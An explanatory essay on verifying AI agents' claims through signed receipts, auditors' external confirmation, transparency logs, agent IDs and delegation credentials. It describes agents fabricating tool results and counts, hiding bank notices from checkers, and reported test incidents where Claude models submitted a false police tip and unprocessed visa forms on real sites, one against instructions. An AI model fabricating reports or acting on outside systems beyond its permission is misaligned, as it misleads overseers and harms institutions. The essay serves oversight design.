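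Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The system caught 94.2% of fabricated tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the scenarios without a falsehood. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% average across the six types of falsehood, since all six are equally common in the benchmark. Basu acknowledges that real agents' falsehoods may be subtler than planted ones.

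These receipts address invention much better than misreading. If a command returns 0 without deleting anything, the runtime signs an accurate record of that 0. If the bank's test environment replies "submitted", the receipt for that reply is also valid. When an agent browses the web through software the runtime doesn't control, the individual steps have no receipts, so Basu falls back on checks such as fetching the cited pages again.

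Someone who takes over the runtime can have it sign a receipt for a payment order that the agent never sent, and the forged receipt will pass the check. Basu's threat model excludes a stolen signing key and tools that return false data. In the published design, the signature covers the hashes, the tool's name and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change "3 results" to "5 results" without invalidating the signature, and a checker would notice only by going back to the original output.

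The operator normally controls the runtime, so the runtime's receipts are not independent records. They can help a company catch its own agent inventing a confirmation, but they offer little to a supplier who distrusts the company. The signing method, HMAC, makes this worse because it uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. To verify the receipts herself, the supplier would need the key, which would also let her forge them.

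## Getting the record from its keeper instead of from the agent

A supplier who distrusts the company's receipts can check her own bank statement. The company can bypass the agent by asking its bank whether the transfer went out and asking the supplier whether the money arrived.

Auditors call getting a record directly from its keeper external confirmation. They often have to check the claims of a company that controls most of the relevant records, so to check the company's bank balance, an auditor writes to the bank, and the bank replies to the auditor. US auditors have had to confirm customers' debts in a similar way since 1939. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023), the profession adopted the rule after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins. The company had reported false inventory and false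 customer debts, and its auditors had missed them because they relied on other procedures.

### The auditor's rules

The international standard is ISA 505. National bodies adopt it with additions of their own, as in the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021) for Australia and the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) for the UK. Auditors of US public companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The details differ, but the auditor has to keep control of the exchange throughout:

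1. She decides what to ask and chooses someone in a position to know the answer, such as the bank official who deals with the account.
2. She makes sure that the address is right, which can include testing it before she sends the request.
3. She sends the request herself, with instructions to reply directly to her.
4. She receives the reply herself. If the bank sends it to the company by mistake, she asks the bank to send it again.

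A direct reply can still be false. The PCAOB lists signs that someone may have intercepted or altered the exchange, such as a reply that comes from a different address, doesn't identify the sender, or includes no trace of the original request. The FRC suggests phoning the supposed sender of an emailed reply to ask whether they sent it.

The wording of the request matters too, because a busy person may confirm a figure without looking it up. An auditor can reduce this risk by leaving the figure blank for the recipient to fill in, although fewer people reply to such requests because they take more work. A company checking on its agent could ask the supplier, "Which of our invoices have you received payment for since 1 March?" instead of "Please confirm that we have paid invoice 212."

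### Parmalat, Peregrine and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, relied on a letter confirming the balance. The SEC alleges in *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, a summary of its lawsuit, that the letter was forged and the account did not exist. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, Parmalat had also forged the account's statements, so comparing them with the letter would not have exposed the forgery.

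It is unclear which control failed. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reports that Grant Thornton prepared a request to the bank but may have let Bonlat post it. The forged reply, on the bank's stationery, was dated 6 March 2003. According to CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, the auditor asked the bank itself on 17 December, and the bank answered the same day that Bonlat had no account there. Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, dates the bank's answer to 9 December and adds that the auditor asked under pressure from Italy's securities regulator. On either date, the forged letter had gone unchallenged for nine months.

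At Peregrine, a US futures broker, the auditor posted the request herself, but to a post office box that the firm's owner, Russell Wasendorf, secretly controlled. The CFTC (2013), which regulates US futures markets, found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and give her the addressed envelope. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature on the form and returned it. The account at U.S. Bank had held an average of $15.7 million since May 2005, while he claimed $200 million or more, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 6601-13* (2013).

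The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, also wrote to the box. Its president told the US Senate in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012) that the NFA had taken the address from a letter that appeared to come from the bank. That letter was forged, like the documents the NFA was using the address to check. The box had raised no suspicion because banks often use one for confirmation requests.

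The fraud came to light in 2012, soon after the NFA told Peregrine it was switching to a web-based confirmation system. Wasendorf had to authorize the firm's participation. He did so on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day. The NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and have its manager join a conference call, and the manager revealed that the account held about $5 million. Peregrine had just reported customer funds of about $380 million, over half of them at that bank. Peregrine's staff arranged the call, which would normally make it weak evidence, but the firm had no reason to fake an answer that would ruin it.

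Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that a trustee held €1.9 billion for it in escrow accounts at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks disowned the documents for those accounts, Wirecard's auditor EY refused to approve the company's financial statements, and Wirecard announced that the money probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that month that EY had for years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee to check earlier escrow balances at a bank in Singapore, without asking the bank. The trustee was nominally an outsider, but the bank kept the records, and EY should have asked it directly.

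### Applying the controls to an agent

A forged supplier invoice raises the same problem as Peregrine's post office box, because the telephone number on the invoice probably belongs to the fraudster. To find out whether the supplier has the money, the company should call a number it had on file before the invoice arrived. If the agent can edit the supplier file, the company needs to get the number from somewhere else, such as an old signed contract.

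The company can check its own bank account without letters or calls. The PCAOB allows auditors to examine a bank's information directly instead of requesting a confirmation. After Peregrine, the NFA drafted a rule requiring brokers to give their regulator view-only online access to the accounts holding customers' money. As Roth explained, the regulator could then check a balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank, and a program could compare it with the broker's daily report.

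A company can arrange something similar by asking its bank for a second login that can view orders and statements but can't make payments. The checker, whether a person or a separate program, should keep this login where the agent can't read it. The checker should also open the live banking site from an address already on file, in case the agent has been working in a test environment.

The agents at the three companies made identical clicks, but such a login would have shown an executed order at one company, an order awaiting the finance director's approval at another, and no order at the third, where the agent was using the test environment.

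For a company registration or a court filing, the checker can search the official register herself. She can use a reference number from the agent, as long as she compares the names, dates and documents in the entry with what the agent was supposed to file. She shouldn't follow the agent's link, because it might lead to a copy of the registry's website.

### Which routes an agent can influence

The table ranks ways of getting a record by how much the agent can influence them, from least to most. The ranking assumes the agent has no access to the checker's login, mailbox or telephone.

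| Route | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| The checker looks at the register or the bank's live system herself | Affect only what it submitted, such as the reference on a payment |
| The record-keeper writes to the checker, who found its address independently | Contact the record-keeper first and suggest an answer |
| The checker calls a known contact | Suggest an answer in the same way, with less chance of leaving a written reply to compare |
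| The record-keeper sends a notice to a mailbox or dashboard that the agent can use | Delete or hide the notice, or change where later ones go |
| The agent forwards an email, attaches a PDF or supplies a link | Alter the document, or choose a genuine one about another transaction |
| The agent supplies a screenshot or describes the record | Invent it |

A call is still a good way to check a written reply that looks suspicious. An agent with access to the company's email may find a call harder to interfere with than a letter sent to the company's general mailbox.

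Notices in a shared mailbox are the easiest records to overrate. The bank may well have written the notice, but the agent can affect which notices the checker sees. If the agent deletes the bank's rejection and leaves the earlier "order received" message, the checker gets a false impression from genuine messages. The agent may not intend to deceive anyone, and may have archived the rejection because someone told it to keep the inbox tidy.

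Accounting dashboards often display transactions imported from a bank, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to edit, exclude or relabel them. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor shouldn't use an intermediary to carry confirmations if the company under audit could override the intermediary's security controls, for example because it owns the intermediary. A checker should likewise bypass any dashboard whose contents the agent can change and look at the bank's own system.

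The ranking covers only the agent's influence over the record. An honest record-keeper can still be mistaken, and even an accurate record may not address what is being checked. The FRC also notes that a software interface may provide evidence that figures are accurate but not that they are complete. For example, a login for one account won't show a payment the agent made from another.

### When no reply comes

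If the record-keeper doesn't reply, the claim remains unconfirmed. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who receives no reply should follow up and, if that fails, look for other evidence, preferably from outside the company. An oral answer alone counts as no response, as does a letter from the bank saying it won't answer. For a payment to a supplier who ignores emails, the company might use its bank's record of the transfer together with later correspondence in which the supplier treats the invoice as settled. If the claim is that the supplier has the money and no other evidence is good enough, the verdict is undecidable.

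A message telling a supplier "we'll assume that the payment arrived unless you tell us otherwise" is what auditors call a negative confirmation. The PCAOB doesn't accept it as sufficient evidence on its own, and the FRC prohibits it in UK audits. The company would hear nothing if the supplier agreed, but also if the message went to a dead address or the agent deleted the supplier's complaint.

The FRC notes that a response rate higher than the auditor expected may point to fraud, just as a lower one may. If forty suppliers who usually take a week to reply all confirm within a minute, the company should find out which person or program is answering their email.

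Sometimes the party being checked tries to block a request to the record's keeper. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit* explains that if a company's managers won't let an auditor send a request, she has to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud. A principal can do the same when the vendor running its agent objects to direct contact with the bank. The vendor may have a good reason, such as a dispute with the other party that a badly timed question could make worse, but the principal shouldn't simply take the vendor's word for it.

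### What asking costs

Direct confirmation can be slow to set up. At Peregrine, Wasendorf authorized the electronic system about three weeks after the NFA began its examination, and at that point the bank had not yet answered anything through it. Once a system is running, checks are much quicker. A few weeks after the fraud came to light, Roth expected to confirm the customer bank accounts of every NFA member broker within about a week.

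Some institutions offer no way to look up a record, or restrict who may ask. According to the SEC notice, many US banks answer auditors' requests only through an intermediary of the kind described above, so the auditor also has to assess the intermediary's security. Where there is no online search, the checker may have to order an official copy or visit the office. If an institution signs its receipts, some of these inquiries could be unnecessary, depending on what it signs.

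Counterparties often have no duty to answer confirmation requests and have good reasons not to. Many companies tell their customers to ignore unexpected messages about their accounts, because fraudsters send messages that look much like these requests. A supplier is more likely to respond if its contract with the company says who may ask and what they may ask about. The company can also send its authorization with the request, as auditors' clients do.

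Getting records from their keeper can also expose private information. A login that lets a checker verify one payment may also show her everyone's salary. The company can ask the bank to limit the login to the account the agent uses, or have a program report only whether a matching payment exists. Asking a supplier for confirmation also reveals at least that the company isn't sure what its agent has done.

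For these reasons, it makes sense to check every payment through the read-only login and to contact suppliers only about large sums, new account numbers and discrepancies. The PCAOB has a useful rule of thumb for unanswered requests. An auditor may not need other evidence if treating every unconfirmed item as completely wrong wouldn't change her conclusion. If an agent reports 200 payments totalling €600,000 and the company can't confirm three of them, worth €90 in total, the company can count those three as unpaid and see whether that changes any of its decisions.

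## What a signed receipt proves and who should sign it

If the bank signed its receipts, the company could skip some of these inquiries. The agent could even forward the receipt, because it couldn't alter the receipt without invalidating the signature. The company would still have to check that the receipt was for the right payment. What else it could conclude would depend on who signed the receipt and what the signer could have known.

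### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows only that a particular key signed these exact bytes, and the key may not be the bank's. Some receipt formats include the signer's public key for convenience, but a forger can sign with his own key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will pass the check. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, calls this "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. The company should get the key from a source that the forger doesn't control, such as the bank's website.

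A signature protects only the data it covers. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, by xkumakichi (2026), proposes a format in which the signature covers the name of the tool the agent used but not a separate field that describes the tool. If that field recorded whether the tool was connected to the bank's live system, someone could change "test" to "live" without invalidating the signature.

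Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and each draft expires within six months. Several people published drafts on agent receipts in 2026. These are individual proposals, not standards, and each carries a notice that others should cite it only as "work in progress".

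*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) is unusually explicit about what a valid receipt does not prove. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in logs that others can check. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026, but the profile for agents is only Toraman's proposal, and nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of it with an outside log. The table lists the limits the draft states, with an example of each.

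| What the receipt does not claim | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| "that the agent was correct, safe, or wise" | The agent paid a forged invoice |
| That the recorded inputs were true or complete | The supplier file contained an old account number |
| That a named person approved this exact action in advance | The finance director approved a different amount |
| That the system receiving the request succeeded | The bank rejected the order |
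| "that any physical effect occurred" | A warehouse robot reported moving a pallet that is still in its old place |

Like "accepted", the status word EXECUTED in Toraman's format is easy to read too much into. It means that the agent's side sent the request or tried to, and the bank may still have refused it. Toraman also warns that a success report from the bank's system does not prove that the action took effect.

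Toraman wants software that checks receipts to report separately whether a receipt is valid and whether it is sufficient for the purpose. Suppose a company asks for proof that the bank executed a payment, and gets a valid receipt showing only that the agent sent the order. If the software reported the receipt as "invalid", the company might suspect a forgery, even though the receipt is genuine.

### Comparing the possible signers

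The easiest arrangement to set up is for the agent's own platform to sign, as with the runtime-signed tool receipts described earlier. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, sends every tool call through a layer that has a receipt signed for it, and claims that the agent therefore cannot perform an undetected operation. This holds only for calls that go through the layer, and only while nobody else can use its key. Gupta's experiments measured how quickly the system caught misbehaviour, not whether someone could forge its receipts. In 150 test episodes, it took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a bad action, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. (Gupta's text describes this as a 12.4% improvement, but the figures imply 45%.)

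Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, is more cautious about a similar design, in which a program running beside the agent enforces the rules and signs the receipts. Anyone who obtains the key, or can run code with the program's privileges, can produce a well-formed log of events that never happened. The operator can usually do this, as with the runtime.

An operator can also keep the key in a gateway, a separate program that inspects the agent's requests and allows or blocks them, so that the agent can't easily forge receipts. In Farley's draft, the gateway signs a receipt for each decision, such as "allow", "deny" or "require_approval". An "allow" receipt proves that the rules permitted the request. It remains valid even if the bank's server crashes a second later and the payment never happens. To record the outcome, the gateway has to issue another receipt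 after it gets the reply.

The gateway can include statements about other parties in its receipts, such as that the supplier has confirmed an account number. Farley treats such a statement as the gateway's own claim unless the supplier also signed it with a key that the checker obtained separately and knows the gateway does not control.

Separate signatures don't always come from independent parties. Toraman suggests that verification software classify any two signers as sharing a key, sharing an administrator, having separate roles in one organisation, or belonging to independent organisations, with "unknown" as the default. Only signatures from independent organisations count as independent evidence. The software has to compare the keys themselves, because an operator could register one key under two names.

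Two parties can also sign the same receipt. In xkumakichi's format, the agent signs first, and the party that delegated the task can then add its signature. If that party declines, the receipt is still valid but carries less weight. The second signature means that the party accepts the record of the delegation, not that it saw the result or checked whether the call succeeded. As xkumakichi acknowledges, the two can collude, and if one operator controls both keys, the second signature adds no independent observer.

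A receipt for an institutional act would be more useful if its two signers had opposing interests. The company wants its debt cleared and the supplier wants to be paid, so if both signed a statement that invoice 212 is settled, either would find it hard to deny later.

The remaining candidate to sign the receipt is the service that receives the agent's request, here the bank. It knows what request it received and how it responded, and neither the agent nor the operator has its signing key.

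| Signer | What it can observe directly | Who can produce a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's platform | The request it sent and the reply it received | The operator |
| The operator's gateway | Whether the rules allowed the request, and what passed through the gateway | The operator |
| The agent and the party that delegated to it | The delegation, and on the agent's side the call and its result | The two together, or the operator alone if it controls both keys |
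| The receiving service | The request that arrived and what the service did with it | The service |

The company should choose the signer based on the claim it wants to verify. It needs a receipt from its own gateway or authorization server to learn whether someone approved the payment, and one from the supplier's bank to learn whether the supplier has the money.

### Sello, a protocol for receipts from the receiving service

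Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the receiving service signs. Figuera calls the agent's principal its owner. If the company's bank supported Sello, a payment would work like this:

1. The company creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message to the company, but only the private key can decrypt it.
2. The agent has an authorization token, a signed credential that it shows to services. The token's issuer writes the company's public key into the token before signing it.
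3. The agent sends the bank a payment order with the token. The bank checks the issuer's signature, then carries out the order or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a receipt containing the type of action, a hash of the order, a hash of its reply, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
5. The bank encrypts the receipt with the company's public key and signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
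6. The bank submits the result to a public log, which returns a proof that it has included the receipt.
7. The company searches the log for the hash of the agent's token, which appears unencrypted on each receipt. It checks the log's proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The bank takes the key from the token because it has no directory of agents' owners, and a dishonest agent asked for a key could supply someone else's. With Sello, replacing the key in the token would invalidate the issuer's signature. This protection depends on a trustworthy issuer, because an operator that issued its own tokens could insert any key.

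Encryption makes it safer to publish the receipts, but anyone can still see which service signed each one. Anyone who has the token can also find all the receipts linked to it, although they can't read them.

The receipt contains only a hash of the order, so the company needs its own copy of the order to use the receipt. If the company takes that copy from the agent's log and the hashes don't match, the logged order differs from the one the agent sent. The company also has to find out what the bank means by "success", as it would with any status word.

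Signed receipts need little storage or computing time. A complete receipt is 467 bytes, however long the order is. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. At the slightly slower speed Figuera measured for batches, a company could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude the delay of sending receipts to a real one.

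Figuera acknowledges that a bank that colludes with the operator can sign a false Sello receipt, and nothing in the receipt will reveal this. The company could look for matching receipts from other services involved in the payment, such as the supplier's bank, which would make collusion harder but not rule it out.

A service can also replay an event by signing a new receipt for something that happened earlier. Figuera proposes that the company treat receipts as duplicates if they have the same signing key, token, action and hashes, and the same time to the nearest second. This rule doesn't catch a replay with a different time, although Figuera expects such a replay to stand out as an anomaly. The rule would also treat two genuine, identical orders from the same second as duplicates, unless each order included something unique, such as an invoice number.

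If the agent never calls a service that supports Sello, no receipt exists, so an empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere.

This describes nearly every case today. Figuera puts Sello's adoption at zero and says services have no reason to issue receipts. That could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only with services that issued them, or if customers paid more for services that did. The first two seem more promising, because a bank has little to gain from signing evidence that customers could use against it.

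Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and concludes that only Sello has the service sign. This may be a little unfair to one of them, Signet. Figuera writes that Signet's server holds its own key and signs its responses, but gives Signet no credit for this in the comparison table.

### How a log proves that it contains a receipt

A public log could contain millions of receipts, and the company shouldn't have to download them all to check whether its own is there. Logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, called the root, which the log signs.

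Suppose the log has eight entries and the company's receipt is the third. The log hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, hashes those in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashes these last two to get the root. To prove that the receipt is in the tree, the log sends the company three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The company hashes its own receipt to get h₃ and calculates:

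h₃₄ = hash(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = hash(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the root that the log's operator signed, the receipt is in the tree. To pass this check with a receipt that isn't in the tree, a dishonest operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which isn't practical.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log with a million entries has about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Some proofs are shorter when the number of entries isn't a power of two. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives a seven-entry example in which the proof for the first entry has three hashes and the proof for the last has two.

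An inclusion proof doesn't show whether the receipt is true, so a false receipt from a colluding bank would get an equally good proof. The log's operator could also keep two trees and show different roots to different people. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that users must treat each log as a trusted third party for this reason. Sello tries to reduce the problem by relying on logs whose roots independent witnesses also sign.

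### Receipts that promise inclusion

Certificate Transparency, the system these two documents describe, also shows how a log can sign a receipt before taking the action the receipt covers. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The authorities submit these certificates to public logs to help people notice any that an authority should not have issued.

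When a log receives a valid certificate, it must immediately return a signed certificate timestamp. In the 2013 version, this timestamp is "the log's promise to incorporate the certificate" into its Merkle tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Logs add new entries in batches, so the certificate may not yet be in the tree when the log signs. The timestamp is therefore a sign of acceptance, in the terms used earlier, and an inclusion proof is needed to show completion, meaning that the certificate is in the tree.

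The promise is still useful because anyone who has the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one after the delay has passed, the timestamp is signed evidence that the promise was broken. Version 2.0 also lets websites send the inclusion proof along with the timestamp.

The mailing-list discussion *Maximum Merge Delay* describes the 2013 text as inconsistent about exactly what the log must do before the deadline. At a minimum, the log should have signed a root that covers the certificate by then, and ideally it would also have published that root.

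Sello can have a similar gap. Figuera suggests that a service reply to the agent before submitting the receipt to the log, so that logging doesn't slow the agent down. A company that searches the log right after a payment may therefore find nothing, and should search again later before concluding that the bank issued no receipt.

### Stolen keys and backdated receipts

A thief who steals the bank's signing key can sign receipts that look exactly like the bank's. The bank can revoke the key, which tells others to stop trusting it, but rejecting every receipt signed with that key would also discard years of genuine ones. Accepting only receipts dated before the revocation doesn't work either. The time on a receipt is "asserted, not attested", as Sahu puts it, so the thief can backdate a forgery.

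Sello uses the time the log added the receipt, which the thief can't choose. Suppose the thief steals the key on 3 March and the bank revokes it from 10 March.

| Receipt | Date written on it | Added to the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 March | 1 March | Accepted |
| Forged | 1 March | 12 March | Rejected |
| Forged | 5 March | 5 March | Accepted |

The forgery from 5 March passes because the log added it before the revocation date. If the bank later learned when the theft took place, it could move the revocation date back to 3 March, but then its genuine receipts from that week would fail too. Sello also lets a checker reuse a saved copy of the key registry for 24 hours, so the checker may accept forgeries for up to a day after the revocation. The method depends on the log's clock being right.

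Without a public log, a signer can ask an outside time-stamping service to sign a hash of the latest records. The signed timestamp shows that the records existed by that time, so nobody could have created them later and backdated them. Sahu recommends this where the exact time matters.

A genuine receipt can also fail the check if the signer has legitimately changed keys. In xkumakichi's format, checkers must use the signer's current keys, and the receipt doesn't identify the key that signed it. If the signer replaces a key and removes the old one from its public listing, nobody can verify the older receipts unless they saved that key. A company that might have to prove a payment years later should store the bank's public key with the receipt, along with evidence of when the bank was using it.

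### What hardware attestation adds

If the agent's own platform signs the receipts, the vendor could replace the software and keep signing with the same key. Hardware attestation can help detect this. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines an agent's signed records with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts up.

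The TPM signs these hashes with its own key, and a separate verifier compares them with the hashes of the approved software. In Sokolov's design, the signed data also includes a hash of the recorded outcome of the agent's action, which ties the evidence to one record. It also includes a random number that the verifier has just chosen, which prevents the vendor from reusing old evidence.

Sokolov tested four cases. The verifier accepted the approved setup, detected a change to the hash standing in for the AI model, detected old evidence sent in response to a new random number, and rejected a forged outcome that came with otherwise valid evidence. The test used a TPM simulated in software, a simplified verifier and an invented agent record, so it shows that the method can work but not how secure it would be on real hardware.

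On real hardware, the company would have to trust the TPM's manufacturer and the verifier instead of relying only on the vendor's word. The platform would also have to measure the AI model, which Sokolov says not all platforms do today. Even then, the evidence would concern only the computer that wrote the record and would not show whether the bank moved any money.

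## Linking a record to a particular agent and its authority

A bank can know what order it received without knowing who sent it. If an agent logs in with the finance director's password, the bank records her name rather than the agent's. Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how this can happen even when the records are genuine.

### A false police tip and twenty visa applications

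On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. The model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in an automated test. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, those fields were optional, and the page had not described any suspect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

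In a similar case, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. A spokesman quoted by NDTV Profit said all of them were incomplete, so the department did not process them.

| | Police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 18 July 2026 | 19 in August and one in May (sources differ on the year of the 19) |
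| Discovered by Anthropic | 28 September 2026 | Apparently late September 2026 |
| Institution notified | 7 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 |

The opinion site PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them all in 2026, with the single application first. The discrepancy may come from reports that give only the months, such as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department's own timestamps would settle the dates. The discovery date is approximate because it comes from a White House statement about several incidents that Anthropic had found in late September.

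Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It confirms that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and that some of the incidents involved US government agencies, but it doesn't name the organisations, so readers can't tell which of its examples, if any, concern visas. In one example that Search Engine Journal describes, a research model sent a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

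The police and the State Department both had authentic records of what they had received, but nothing published so far suggests that either knew an AI agent was responsible until Anthropic told them. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the police would still have had only an anonymous tip in a spam folder. Anthropic found most of the cases by reading transcripts of its own tests, in a review it began in July. It took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

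### Which agent, for whom and with what permission

Anthropic's transcripts showed which model was behind the tip and whom it was acting for. No customer had set the task, so Anthropic was both the operator and the principal.

It is less clear whether the agent had permission. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic, judging by the transcript, thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The White House, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". These descriptions partly concern different permissions, since the operator had not forbidden the agent to submit forms, but the police had not agreed to receive invented evidence. An agent may need permission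 from its principal to act and from the institution to use its system, and a record of one permission is not evidence of the other.

Suppose a company runs one agent for suppliers and another for payroll, and both use the bookkeeper's login. The bank statement shows that a payment left the account, but not whether the bookkeeper, the supplier agent or the payroll agent made it. Even an agent's name may not be enough to identify the sender, because the same program can run in several sessions at once, each with different instructions. To find out what went wrong with a payment, the company needs to know which session sent it, who gave that session its task, and who, if anyone, approved the amount and the account number.

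### IDs for AI systems

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a chat session, an identifier and making information about that instance available to the people who deal with it. They compare this to an aircraft's registration, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another. The information could include the system's safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They consider IDs most warranted where a system can have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people.

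If the Philadelphia tip had carried such an ID, the police could have seen at once that it came from an AI system and contacted the company that ran it, instead of waiting for the company to read its transcripts.

The operator's software would need to add the ID to every request, whatever the model writes in the form, and the website would need to read and store it. If the website had only added an optional field for the ID, Claude would probably have left it blank, as it did with the name. An ID that anyone can type is also easy to copy. The operator could sign it, but the website would then need to get the operator's public key from a trustworthy source, as with any signed receipt.

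A missing ID proves little about whether a request came from a person or an agent, because people don't have IDs and neither do agents whose operators want to avoid being identified. Until most operators adopt IDs, a website that treats every request without one as human will misclassify many of the agents it most needs to identify.

### Delegation that other parties can check

An ID can show which agent sent a payment order without showing whether the company asked for it. Zhao and colleagues cite *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that aims to let others verify who authorized an agent to act.

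The proposal builds on two widely used systems. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and OpenID Connect lets a website learn from another service, such as Google, who has signed in. South and colleagues combine three credentials:

- one that identifies the person, issued by the service where she signs in;
- one that identifies the agent;
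- a delegation credential, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do for that person and until when.

The delegation credential might allow the supplier agent to pay invoices of up to €5,000 from one account until the end of October. A bank that received it with a payment order could check that the finance director had delegated authority to this agent and that the order was within the limits. If the payroll agent presented the same credential, the bank would see that the agent's identity didn't match the one in the credential.

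A numerical limit is easy to check, but people usually give agents instructions in ordinary language, such as "pay the invoices that look right". Someone has to turn these instructions into rules that software can enforce, and South and colleagues suggest using explicit access rules that a person can review. The bank can then verify that the agent followed the rules, but only the finance director can judge whether the rules match what she meant.

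### Why a click on "approve" may not be authorization

A user had confirmed one of the March emails in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server had no grant for it. *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this kind of confirmation from a grant. As an IETF working group draft, it has more backing than the individual proposals on receipts, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

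AIMS uses OAuth, and the agent carries each grant from the authorization server in an access token. The service that receives the token either verifies its signature or checks it with the server. According to Zhao and colleagues, the draft says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the server. An agent can obtain some grants on its own behalf, so anyone who wants proof of human approval must check the type of grant.

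The rule may seem fussy, since the finance director clicked "approve" either way. But the chat window is part of the agent's software, and the agent's own side writes the record of the click. Zhao and colleagues prove that this can't be enough to support a claim that a person approved every action. Their argument compares two possible histories:

1. In one history, the director approves a payment of €4,800 to the supplier. The agent's log contains her confirmation, and no independent record mentions it.
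2. In the other, she approves nothing, but the agent's software writes the same line in its log. Every independent record is the same as before.
3. A checker who reads only these records must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second, so the sound verdict is "undecidable".

The argument also applies if the authorization server recorded an approval but omitted an important detail. If the entry reads "payment approved" without an account number, the director may have approved a payment to the supplier's account while the agent sent the money somewhere else. A useful grant therefore specifies the amount, the recipient and anything else that determines the payment's effect.

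AIMS doesn't yet require this. Zhao and colleagues point out that AIMS's seven minimum fields for audit records include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A company could record every required field and still be unable to show which account the director approved. The draft says that interactions with the user while an agent is working may need more specification. It also leaves each organisation to decide which actions need approval.

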